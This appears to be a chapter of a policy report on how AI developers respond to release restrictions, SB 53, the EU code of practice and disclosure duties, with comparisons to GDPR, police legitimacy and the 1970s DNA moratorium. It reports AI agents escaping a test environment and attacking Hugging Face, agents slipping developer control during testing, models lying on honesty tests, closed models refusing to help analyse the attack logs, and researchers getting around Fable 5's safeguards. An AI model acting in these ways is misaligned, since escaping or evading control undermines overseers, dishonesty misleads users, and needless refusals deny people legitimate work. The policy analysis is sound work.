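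### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government restricted the release of a frontier AI model for the first time. On 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government early access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days. This was voluntary, and the Center for American Progress, a think tank, points out that the order expressly ruled out using the section on early access to create a mandatory licence.

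A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave a small group of cybersecurity partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive told the treasury secretary about the workaround on 11 June.

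The next afternoon the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get government approval before giving either model to any user abroad or to any foreign national. The letter warned of civil and criminal penalties. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about ten that evening it had switched off both models for everyone.

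Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* adds a possible motive, the fear that China might access or copy the model. Officials also had older reasons to distrust Anthropic, including its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Herrera and Nolan cite a report that the company had extended access to Mythos to about 50 organisations beyond those the administration had approved.

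The two sides disagree about what happened in the hours before the letter. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that he refused. A senior official told Politico, in a remark quoted by IAPP, that the government turned to export controls only "after begging them for hours to work with us". *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source at Anthropic who said that the government phoned at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and didn't explain the threat. Both accounts could be partly true, since officials may have spent hours asking for a withdrawal without showing Anthropic evidence it found convincing.

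Anthropic obeyed the order and criticised it publicly. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop almost all new releases, but said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". On the government's account, Anthropic refused a request and complied once the request became an order. Turning down an informal request breaks no law and is weak evidence that a company would defy a binding rule.

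Many outsiders thought the order went too far. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had seen Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the model the kind of questions that people defending computer systems need to ask. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground", partly because export law wasn't designed for models that people use over the internet. A separate LawAI commentary took no side on whether the order was wise but argued that Congress urgently needed to pass a proper framework. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that some European politicians called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch".

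On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, more than 100 of them according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back online the next day. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He kept the option of reimposing the controls if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed.

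The underlying danger seems to have been small. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same software flaws. In the one case where Fable had shown how to exploit a flaw, every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but government researchers agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The company still added a filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and acknowledged that the filter also stops harmless requests more often.

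The order also affected OpenAI, which it didn't name. At the government's request, OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners before a full launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal". OpenAI may have come to regard early government review as normal, or it may have wanted to avoid Anthropic's experience. One person told Axios that companies would no longer "screw with the White House", which describes fear more than a new norm.

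For people drafting rules, the episode is good evidence that a large company will obey a release restriction even if it considers the restriction unjustified. Anthropic depended partly on federal contracts, had filed for a stock market listing and could switch the models off within hours. An open-weight developer with no such ties might behave differently. It would also have been unable to withdraw its model by day four, when the order against Fable arrived.

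### The industry letter on open-weight models

The success of Kimi K3 led some officials to consider restricting Chinese open-weight models, and American companies worried that new rules would reach beyond those models. On 24 July 2026, six weeks after the order, 25 open-weight developers and allied organisations made their case in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Google and OpenAI joined that weekend, and Willison counted 235 signatories by 2 August.

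The letter begins with the open-source programmers of the 1980s and presents open-weight AI as the continuation of their work. This link to professional identity makes a release restriction hard to accept. The signatories also make the practical argument that open weights let small organisations build on advanced models without training their own, increase competition, and let many outsiders look for flaws. They admit that a developer loses control of weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they still oppose prohibition and want protections based on "real and demonstrated harms".

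A recent attack supported their point about defence. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the records of the attack, commercial closed models refused to help for security reasons, so it used open models on its own computers. The article also describes the companies' financial interests. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run models, while OpenAI and Anthropic earn their revenue from models that only they control.

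Commercial interest doesn't predict every company's position. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on 22 July that both companies were warning politicians about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI signed the letter a few days later. The letter doesn't say how officials should treat a model that fails a safety test, so OpenAI may have supported open weights in general while still worrying about the most capable ones.

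The signatories asked the government not to pass a rule and didn't threaten to break one, so none of this was defiance. A drafter can learn from the letter which arguments opponents would use and how quickly they could organise, but not how many of them would disobey.

Anthropic didn't sign the letter. In a reply published on 27 July, Amodei wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called such models a public good when they lack dangerous capabilities. He agreed with much of the letter but not with its claim that wide access helps defenders. He argued that in biology, an attacker with a capable model might quickly make a dangerous virus, while producing and distributing a defence would take years. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with an exemption for weaker models from start-ups and universities.

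The remaining disagreement is mostly about when to restrict a model. The letter's signatories want restrictions to follow demonstrated harm, while Amodei wants tests to determine before release whether restrictions are needed, because nobody can withdraw the weights afterwards.

### The case for a power to block releases

The argument for restricting releases is strongest when a mistake can't be undone. Suppose that delaying Halden's model by a month would cause the company and its customers 10 units of harm, and that there is a 2 per cent chance the model has a dangerous ability that a month of testing would reveal. If Halden publishes the weights, that ability would cause 1,000 units of harm. If Halden runs the model on its own servers, it could withdraw the model after the first incidents, which would limit the harm to 100 units.

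If Halden plans to publish the weights, the delay prevents an average of 0.02 × 1,000, or 20 units of harm, which is twice the loss it causes. For the hosted model, it prevents 0.02 × 100, or 2 units, which is much less than the loss it causes. The same suspicion can therefore justify holding back an open-weight model and leaving a hosted one online. The difference would be smaller if a single user could cause a disaster before anyone noticed.

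The availability of foreign models can make a delay no longer worthwhile. If people could do three-quarters of the damage with a foreign model anyway, delaying Halden's open-weight model prevents only 5 units of harm, which is less than the 10 units lost by the delay. Modified models without safeguards are also already on sale, and restricting new releases would not remove them. Amodei accepts part of this objection and says that testing would have to be global and include China to be effective.

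Supporters can also argue that voluntary restraint is unreliable because a careful developer may lose customers to a rival that skips the tests, as in the earlier testing game. A credible power to block releases would make skipping them less profitable.

Anthropic has asked for such a power several times. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reports that shortly before the order against Fable, Amodei argued that the government should be able to block or reverse a release when outside assessments find unacceptable risks. Even after losing access to its own models for more than two weeks, the company wrote to California's governor on 15 October with a detailed version of the idea, which Stanciuc (2026) describes in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky*.

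Under this proposal, independent evaluators would tell the state's attorney general about serious risks. The attorney general could then go to court if a model posed a near-term risk of catastrophe, and a judge could forbid the company to release the model, use it internally or continue developing it. Anthropic has also circulated a draft federal bill with a similar process, in which the Commerce Department would ask for the court order. In recommendations sent to California on 20 October, OpenAI supported shutdown controls and safety auditors inside companies, but not court orders to block risky models.

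Critics see self-interest in proposals like these. Sacks had already accused Anthropic of using fear to win rules that favour it, and a power to block releases would probably hurt open-weight rivals more than a company that can patch its model after release. But Anthropic would be subject to the same power, and it knows better than its rivals how damaging it is to lose a product overnight.

A more serious objection is that officials may be wrong. If Anthropic's tests of Fable are right, the government took a widely used model offline over an ability that weaker models already had. A court might have caught that mistake by asking what the model let people do that they couldn't do before. But judges can also be wrong about technical evidence, and a developer can't recover the weeks it loses if competitors release models in the meantime.

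### Terms that may lower resistance

Anthropic objected more to the procedure behind the June order than to the power it used. It complained of missing reasons, weak evidence and a rule aimed at one company, and it asked for a process set out in law. This is one developer's public position, and other developers may object to the power itself. But most of these complaints match Sherman's condition that people see a punishment as arbitrary, and a drafter can address them easily.

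Officials should first give written reasons for a restriction. If they tell Halden which test the model failed and what a user could do with the result, its engineers can check the finding and may be able to fix the flaw. Some details will be too dangerous to publish, so the law could require a confidential explanation to the company and a shorter public one. The public version matters because other developers will judge whether Halden was treated fairly, and they can't do that from a letter without evidence.

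A restriction should also expire automatically unless the state renews it. The judges in Bernstein's case objected to a system without a firm deadline, and Halden can plan around 30 days much more easily than around an open-ended review. The regulator may need longer than a short limit allows to test an unfamiliar ability. Letting officials extend the limit only after showing a judge their findings so far would deal with most such cases.

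A right to appeal to a court makes open refusal look less principled, but the appeal has to be quick. A ruling a year after the planned release would do little for Halden or for anyone who was in danger while the court considered whether to block the model.

Researchers and defenders could keep limited access during the pause. The government restored access to Mythos 5 for selected organisations before the general public. This approach fits the experiments in which a forbidden act lost some of its appeal once people had another way to reach the same goal. But an approved list causes new resentment if it contains only large American companies. A university biologist or an open-source maintainer would need a realistic way to join.

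Deciding a rule's start date well in advance may help developers accept the rule as certain, but Zimmermann's hurry in 1991 shows the danger of a long warning. An open-weight developer that expects a restriction in January has a reason to publish in December, perhaps before it has finished testing, and its model will stay available after the law takes effect. A long notice period does little harm for hosted models, but for open weights the drafter could keep the period short or make the law apply to any model above the threshold that a developer hasn't yet published when the bill is announced.

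Halden's law might then require 30 days' notice before anyone publishes the weights of a model whose first tests gave a worrying result. The regulator could impose a pause of up to seven days if it gave written reasons, but would need a judge's approval for anything longer. Vetted researchers would keep their access throughout. A hosted model could launch without the notice period, because the regulator could still ask a court to take it offline.

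## Requiring evaluations and disclosure

A law that makes Halden test its model and publish the results should provoke less resistance than a ban, because the company still decides whether to release the model. Halden can release a model that did badly, although customers and rivals will know about the results. Its engineers lose some time to the tests and can no longer choose to skip them.

A disclosure duty can still provoke a fight if it forces a company to reveal secrets or take a public position. In 2024 a US appeals court sided with X Corp., the owner of the social network X, against a California law that made platforms report how they defined and handled content such as hate speech. The judges thought the state was probably forcing the company to express opinions on controversial subjects. Halden would find that argument harder to make about a list of test results.

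### Four duties under SB 53

California's SB 53 relies more on disclosure than on rules about how to build or test a model. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) contains four main duties for a large frontier developer.

The developer must publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects. These include the thresholds it uses to recognise dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model reaches a threshold, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased model weights. With each new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it has to describe what it removed and keep the full version for five years.

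The company must then follow its own framework. It can change the framework at any time, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, unless the company made them in good faith and had reasonable grounds.

The reporting duty covers "critical safety incidents", which the law defines narrowly. Most of the definition applies only after a death, an injury or a catastrophe, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

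Developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. From January 2027, the office must give the legislature and the governor an annual report on incidents, without naming companies. If developers see that report, they could learn how often other companies' models fail.

Finally, the developer must protect safety staff who report dangers or breaches. It must give them an anonymous internal channel and update them monthly on any investigation. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that her report contributed to the retaliation, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have treated her the same way without the report. These protections may do more to improve norms than the published documents, because they strengthen the position of the people most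 likely to notice a weak test.

### Commitment or empty promises

When California's legislature passed SB 53, it noted that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice. The law therefore required these companies to keep doing what they had already chosen to do, which is the easiest starting point for a rule that lawmakers plan to tighten in steps. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right first step because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi and colleagues add that companies hold much of the relevant expertise, and that company disclosures should give lawmakers evidence for later rules.

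Letting developers write the framework could also make them more committed to it. Halden's engineers can hardly dismiss a test they chose themselves as the work of ignorant officials. A self-written framework also avoids the resentment that Miami's substitute detergents met, and a researcher can quote it when a manager wants to cut the testing short.

But a law that punishes companies for breaking their promises gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose Halden's framework promises 40 hours of testing by biologists, while a rival's promises "appropriate expert review". If both companies do only 10 hours, Halden has broken the law and the rival probably hasn't. Halden's lawyers may suggest copying the rival's wording next year.

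Anthropic's documents fit this pattern. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the company endorsed SB 53 but did not use its detailed voluntary policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to comply. Just before the law took effect, it published a separate, much less detailed framework that defined levels of risk without tying any binding safeguards to them. In February 2026 it also removed the voluntary policy's central promise, which was to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds.

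A thin legal document doesn't prove that Anthropic tests its models less, and competition may explain the February change better than SB 53 does. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. His account still suggests that very strict promises can be dangerous, because they give a company reason to hope its tests find nothing.

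Gallagher describes a different problem at Elon Musk's company xAI, which promised in August 2025 not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time, and argued that the limit didn't apply to coding models. A later model lied 49 per cent of the time. These cases show how frameworks can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens, because Gallagher draws on the records of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that looks for broken promises.

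### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework intended to satisfy both SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. It covers four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. A model can reach one of three tiers. A model in the top tier for cyberattacks could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

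In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of failing to use these tiers. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without assigning any of them a tier in any category. The Midas Project counted at least three violations of SB 53 during the year. OpenAI had published evaluations under its older Preparedness Framework and given Astra that framework's highest rating for cyber risk, but the framework doesn't include an assessment of loss of control.

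OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it had complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices fit specific legal requirements.

The wording of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives the company some room to defend itself. OpenAI says it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It sets out no tiers for manipulation and does not expressly promise to publish a tier for every model. However, it says it reviews the tiers in each category before accepting a model's remaining risk, and publishes details of its assessments when a model launches.

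SB 53 also requires developers to summarise the results of assessments carried out under their frameworks. If OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control under the new framework, it should have published a summary of the result. If it made no such assessment, it's hard to see how it followed the framework. OpenAI could reply that it addressed the same risk elsewhere in the model's safety report. Only the attorney general can take the question to court.

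A company that writes its own safety rules can also claim to know best what they mean. In a similar dispute in February, the Midas Project argued that OpenAI's own rules required extra safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI called the rules' wording "ambiguous", as Fortune (2026) reported, and said the safeguards were needed only for models that could also work independently for long periods.

If the Midas Project is right about the missing tiers, OpenAI broke the law without defying it. The company never claimed that California had no right to demand a framework or that ignoring one was a matter of principle. It insisted that it had complied, and so publicly accepted that developers ought to follow their frameworks. The breach could have been an accident caused by running two overlapping frameworks. It would still weaken the norm if other developers concluded that nobody checks compliance,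 but it wouldn't give them an example of principled defiance to follow.

California next acted on a different matter, the July attack in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September and sued the company on 16 November. The subpoena announcement, the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), said his office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law.

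The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, misled the public about its safeguards and refused to give investigators full details of its incidents. According to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026), OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singled out the company for a problem every major lab had identified. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general.

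### Why OpenAI asked for a stricter law

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but on 21 August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company as the first major lab to call for changes. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to improve security throughout development. It defined these incidents narrowly, as behaviour that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

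That definition closely matches what had happened a month earlier. According to the state's complaint, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days, and OpenAI has said it found out only when Hugging Face told it. Constantin reports that the attack triggered no disclosure duty in California, because nobody had died or been injured and the damage was nowhere near a catastrophe. OpenAI made the attack public voluntarily.

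The incident therefore explains the timing and subject of OpenAI's request better than the law does. SB 53 had been in force for almost eight months without such a request. The law may still have helped, since OpenAI had already written a framework and knew that complying was manageable. The law also let OpenAI propose an amendment instead of a new statute.

Commercial interest probably shaped the terms. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI's new safeguards required "substantial engineering work", used a meaningful amount of computing power and delayed research, so OpenAI would gain if its rivals faced the same burdens. It also had to reassure regulators and investors. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI could expect the new duty to affect its largest competitors as well as smaller ones.

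The proposal may still be sincere, and the public may benefit from it whatever the motive. But the proposal is weak evidence that SB 53 changed OpenAI's norms. Stronger evidence would be support for a duty that burdened OpenAI more than its rivals, or a full account of its other incidents. The state says the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A developer that had come to see disclosure as normal would presumably describe those cases without waiting for a subpoena.

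### The EU code and the companies that refused it

The EU's code of practice sets out detailed ways to meet the AI Act's general duties. The Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere could comment. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final version on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. It has three chapters:

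- Transparency: providers fill in a standard form describing the model, its training and its intended uses.
- Copyright: providers adopt a copyright policy, respect website owners' instructions not to collect their content and deal with complaints.
- Safety and security: providers of models with systemic risk write a safety framework, evaluate their models, send the AI Office a report on each one and report serious incidents.

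Kroet reports in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* that signatories can expect more legal certainty and that companies that do not sign will face more inspections. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, along with many smaller companies. No large Chinese developer was on the first list, which the Commission published in August 2025.

Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Kaplan said it created legal uncertainty and included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Like some European businesses, he was also concerned that it would slow AI development in Europe. These objections are to the code's content and the Commission's authority, and they are compatible with testing dangerous models. Meta had published its own safety framework five months earlier.

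xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright provisions overreach. So xAI accepted the chapter with the heaviest testing duties and rejected the ones about documents and copyright. For at least one developer with a combative reputation, mandatory evaluation wasn't the most objectionable part. The signature is only a promise, though, and xAI soon found an exception to the limit it had set itself on dishonest models.

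Refusing the code became riskier on 2 August 2026, when the EU's rules on AI models became enforceable, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported. Under the Act, Meta must still document its models and adopt a copyright policy. For any model with systemic risk, it must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report incidents and protect the model from theft. xAI has to meet the documentation and copyright duties in some way other than following the code. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on sale before August 2025 into compliance.

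The Commission expects companies outside the code to explain how their own measures satisfy the Act, for example by comparing them with the code's. Meta may therefore do more paperwork than it would have as a signatory, but it gained the freedom to choose its methods and a chance to object in public.

A voluntary code can be useful to people drafting rules because a company with strong objections can refuse to sign it and still be bound by the underlying duty. In terms of reactance theory, Meta restored some of its freedom by refusing, which does little harm to safety as long as the Commission enforces the Act against it. If the Commission doesn't, other developers will learn that refusing was less burdensome than signing.

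### What data protection law changed

AI safety laws are too new for us to know what companies do after several years of mandatory disclosure. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 and offers a longer record. It requires organisations to explain how they use personal data, to have a legal basis for using it, such as consent, and to be able to show that they comply. The evidence comes from websites and firms, few of which develop AI.

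The visible changes came quickly. For *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (2019), Degeling and colleagues monitored the most popular websites in each EU country. The share displaying a notice about cookies, the small files that let companies track visitors, rose from about 46 per cent in January 2018 to 62 per cent just after the law took effect. Nearly three-quarters of the sites that already had a privacy policy updated it around the same time.

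Many of the notices did not give visitors a fair choice. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens and colleagues collected consent banner designs from 680 of the 10,000 most popular websites in Britain. Only 11.8 per cent of the sites met three basic legal conditions: the visitor had to consent by a clear action, rejecting had to be as easy as accepting, and the site could not tick any boxes in advance.

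In an experiment, the researchers also showed 40 people different banners as they browsed the web. When the first page had no button for rejecting everything, consent rose by 22 to 23 percentage points. Websites that earned money from tracking therefore had a good reason to hide the button, since they could appear to comply while getting much the same data as before.

For *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* (2020), Matte, Bielova and Santos tested 560 European websites closely and found at least one suspected violation on 54 per cent of them. In their wider sample of 1,426 sites, 27 were bolder and recorded that a visitor had agreed even after the visitor had refused.

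Some firms did change what they did with data. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer et al., 2024) uses records from a large cloud computing provider to compare European firms with similar American ones. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European firms stored 26 per cent less data and used 15 per cent less computing power than they would have without it. A company can't produce that result by rewriting its privacy policy. But the law had made data more expensive to hold, so the drop doesn't show that managers came to care more about privacy.

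Another real change was temporary. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) that websites cut the number of outside technology companies they used by about 15 per cent in the week after the law took effect, but the number had returned to its earlier level by the end of 2018. Website owners may have feared early enforcement and relaxed when little happened.

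The GDPR also created a profession of data protection officers. Organisations across Europe appointed hundreds of thousands of them, with a budget, a legal role and colleagues in the same job elsewhere. An AI safety law might similarly strengthen the people inside a company who already want more testing. But the legal scholar Ari Waldman argues in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) that many companies treat such posts, along with training sessions and audit files, as proof of compliance in themselves. His interviews suggest that these measures often had little influence on product design.

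Open refusal was rare. Some American newspapers blocked European readers when the law took effect, but that was avoidance, since it kept them out of the law's reach. Most companies that disliked the law did as little as they could under it. An AI disclosure law is therefore more likely to produce safety reports that nobody can use than open refusal.

The two kinds of result differ in what the company stood to lose. Deleting unneeded data reduced a firm's legal risk and storage bill, while a fair consent banner cost a website advertising revenue every day. Similarly, Halden benefits from tests that find a flaw before its customers do, and is likely to run those properly. It has more reason to weaken a test that could delay a profitable launch, so outsiders need to be able to check that test.

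### An experiment with student developers

Poor compliance can also come from a lack of skill. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025) asked 194 participants in a graduate course on software and machine learning to explain a hypothetical AI device that screens people with diabetes for eye disease. The task was about eight hours long, and the explanations had to comply with a written policy and make sense to outsiders such as nurses and patients.

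In one experiment, researchers gave some participants a one-sentence policy asking for clear, plain-language documentation, and gave others the same sentence plus a detailed list of requirements. The stated purpose was to help people work with the device in some versions and to protect their dignity in others, and some versions had no stated purpose. These differences had little effect. Participants often ignored the policy, and their explanations were poor under every version.

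A second experiment added stronger enforcement and specified exactly who the explanations were for. Participants followed the policy's formal requirements more closely, but most of their explanations still didn't suit medical staff or patients. Many relied on jargon or on technical charts more useful to a programmer than a nurse. Nahar and colleagues describe some of this work as box-ticking.

The participants had no obvious reason to resent the policy and had attended lectures and a lab session on explaining AI systems. They could produce the charts but struggled to imagine what a nurse would need, and enforcement couldn't teach them that. The same could happen at Halden if a law requires engineers to assess whether their model would help someone make a biological weapon. Engineers who know little biology might run many tests and still fail to test what matters.

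The experiment is some of the closest available evidence on how developers respond to rules, but its subjects were students working for a grade, not specialists at a frontier company, and explaining a medical device is a different skill from testing a model for danger. A large lab can also hire biologists. The result is most relevant to smaller developers and to any requirement that engineers write for the public.

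### Duties likely to become routine

Reporting defined incidents by a fixed deadline has the best chance of becoming ordinary practice. Security teams already investigate and record breaches, and OpenAI's framework assigns AI incidents to a similar process. It is also clear what triggers a report and whose job it is to respond. But California defines incidents so narrowly that teams will rarely have one to report, which makes it hard to form a habit. Including near misses such as the Hugging Face attack would make reporting more regular.

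Requiring developers to run a known set of tests before each release is almost as promising. Large developers already publish a safety report, often called a system card, with each new model, and SB 53 lets them use it to meet the law's reporting duty. Engineers can add a test to the release process once and then run it every time. A testing requirement works best if the law names the dangers to test for and requires results in a comparable form, but lets developers keep their own tools where those are good enough. Drafters would have to update the list of dangers as models change, or engineers would keep running tests that every model passes.

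Safety frameworks are becoming routine documents. OpenAI wrote one framework for both California and the EU, and METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, released a free template based mainly on the EU code's safety chapter. Shared wording helps a small company see what its peers consider normal, but a company can also fill in a template without changing its practices. A framework therefore needs some specific promises that outsiders can check, such as the minimum time testers will get with a model.

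Independent testing will probably take longer to become established. Developers have to give outsiders access to unreleased models, and there must be enough qualified testers who don't depend on the developer for their income. OpenAI's framework says only that the company "may" ask for outside help. But independent testing addresses the weakness that consent banners exposed, which is that the company that gains from a poor result also controls the design.

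A general duty to assess risks "as appropriate" is the least likely to change what engineers do. It provokes little resistance because a company can satisfy it with almost anything. The student experiment also suggests that even willing developers may not know what good work looks like. If a drafter starts with a general duty in order to win acceptance, they could add worked examples and training, then replace the vague terms with specific tests once several developers have shown they can run them.

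## Deciding who writes the rule and how it is justified

According to procedural justice theory, people judge an authority partly by how it reaches its decisions. Two states could pass identical testing laws, one after consulting developers and biologists for a year and answering their objections in public, the other after writing the law in private with help from Halden's largest rival. The theory predicts that Halden will obey the first state's law more readily.

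### From fair treatment to compliance

The psychologist Tom Tyler, who did the most to develop the theory, identified four things that make a procedure seem fair:

- Voice: people can put their case before the authority decides.
- Neutrality: the authority relies on facts and applies the same rules to everyone.
- Respect: officials are polite and take people's rights seriously.
- Trustworthy motives: officials seem to be trying to do right by the people affected.

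In Tyler's account, when an authority treats people fairly, they see it as more legitimate and obey it even when they dislike its decision and nobody is watching. That would help a regulator that can't watch most safety tests.

Tom Tyler's main evidence comes from a 1984 survey of 1,575 Chicago residents about everyday offences such as speeding, littering and drink-driving. He interviewed 804 of them again a year later. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he reported that people who considered the police and courts legitimate said they broke the law less often, even after he accounted for how likely they thought punishment was. Among people who had dealt with the police or courts, being treated fairly affected their view of legitimacy more than getting the result they wanted.

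Other researchers have found the same pattern. Across 64 studies from 1990 to 2018, procedural justice, legitimacy and compliance all correlated with one another, though the strength of the correlations varied widely. But someone who already trusts the police may be more likely both to see a traffic stop as fair and to obey the law, without the officer's behavior causing either. Nagin and Telep, in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, accept that these attitudes are correlated. After reviewing newer studies, they still saw a lack of evidence that training officials to act more fairly makes people more law-abiding. Pina-Sánchez and Brunton-Smith (2020), in *Reassessing the Relationship Between Procedural Justice and Police Legitimacy*, accounted for the order in which young offenders' views changed and found it unclear whether police fairness builds legitimacy.

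Experiments on whether fairer treatment improves attitudes to the police have had mixed results. Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Procedural justice and police legitimacy*, combined evaluations of police programmes and concluded that fairer conversations do improve people's attitudes. In the best-known trial, police in Queensland ran 60 roadside breath-testing operations. At half of them, chosen at random, officers followed a script that explained the test, invited the driver's views and thanked the driver. Those drivers later rated the police more highly than the other drivers did, but only about 13 per cent of all the drivers returned the questionnaire. When researchers repeated the experiment in Scotland, drivers stopped under the new approach were less satisfied than the others. The researchers suspected that officers who felt badly treated by their own managers had delivered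 it poorly.

A trial published in 2022, covering 120 crime hot spots in three American cities, also measured crime. Some officers received 40 hours of training in procedural justice. Recorded crime was 14 per cent lower in the places they patrolled than in those with standard patrols, and residents there were less likely to think that the police harassed people. Yet residents didn't consider the police more legitimate. The training may have worked, but apparently not in the way Tyler described.

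The experimental evidence for giving people a voice is clearer. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley (1990) had an experimenter set students a work target. Some students could comment before the decision, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who commented beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who commented afterwards, when they could no longer affect the target, still thought it fairer than those who could not comment did. This result is weak support for holding a sham consultation with AI companies, which employ people to compare each draft with the last and would soon notice that nothing had changed.

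All these findings come from individuals, and most concern police encounters lasting a few minutes. The nearest evidence from regulated firms is also a correlation, between American nursing home managers' view of the rules and the quality of their service. Consulting a company may also not amount to consulting its researchers. If Halden sends a lobbyist to every hearing, the engineers who design its tests may still feel that strangers wrote the law. A drafter who wants to influence them needs to ask them directly, perhaps in technical workshops that their managers don't attend.

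### The biologists' moratorium on recombinant DNA

In the 1970s, molecular biologists wrote safety rules for their own field before any law required them. They had learned to join DNA from different organisms, making what is called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that normally lives in the human gut. In 1971 another biologist asked him what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment. Two years later, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer demonstrated a method simple enough for many laboratories to use. Scientists at a conference that summer voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the danger, and the academy put Berg in charge of a committee.

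In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* and other journals. They asked scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. The letter had no legal force. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory observed the moratorium, including the laboratories of signatories who had wanted to do such experiments.

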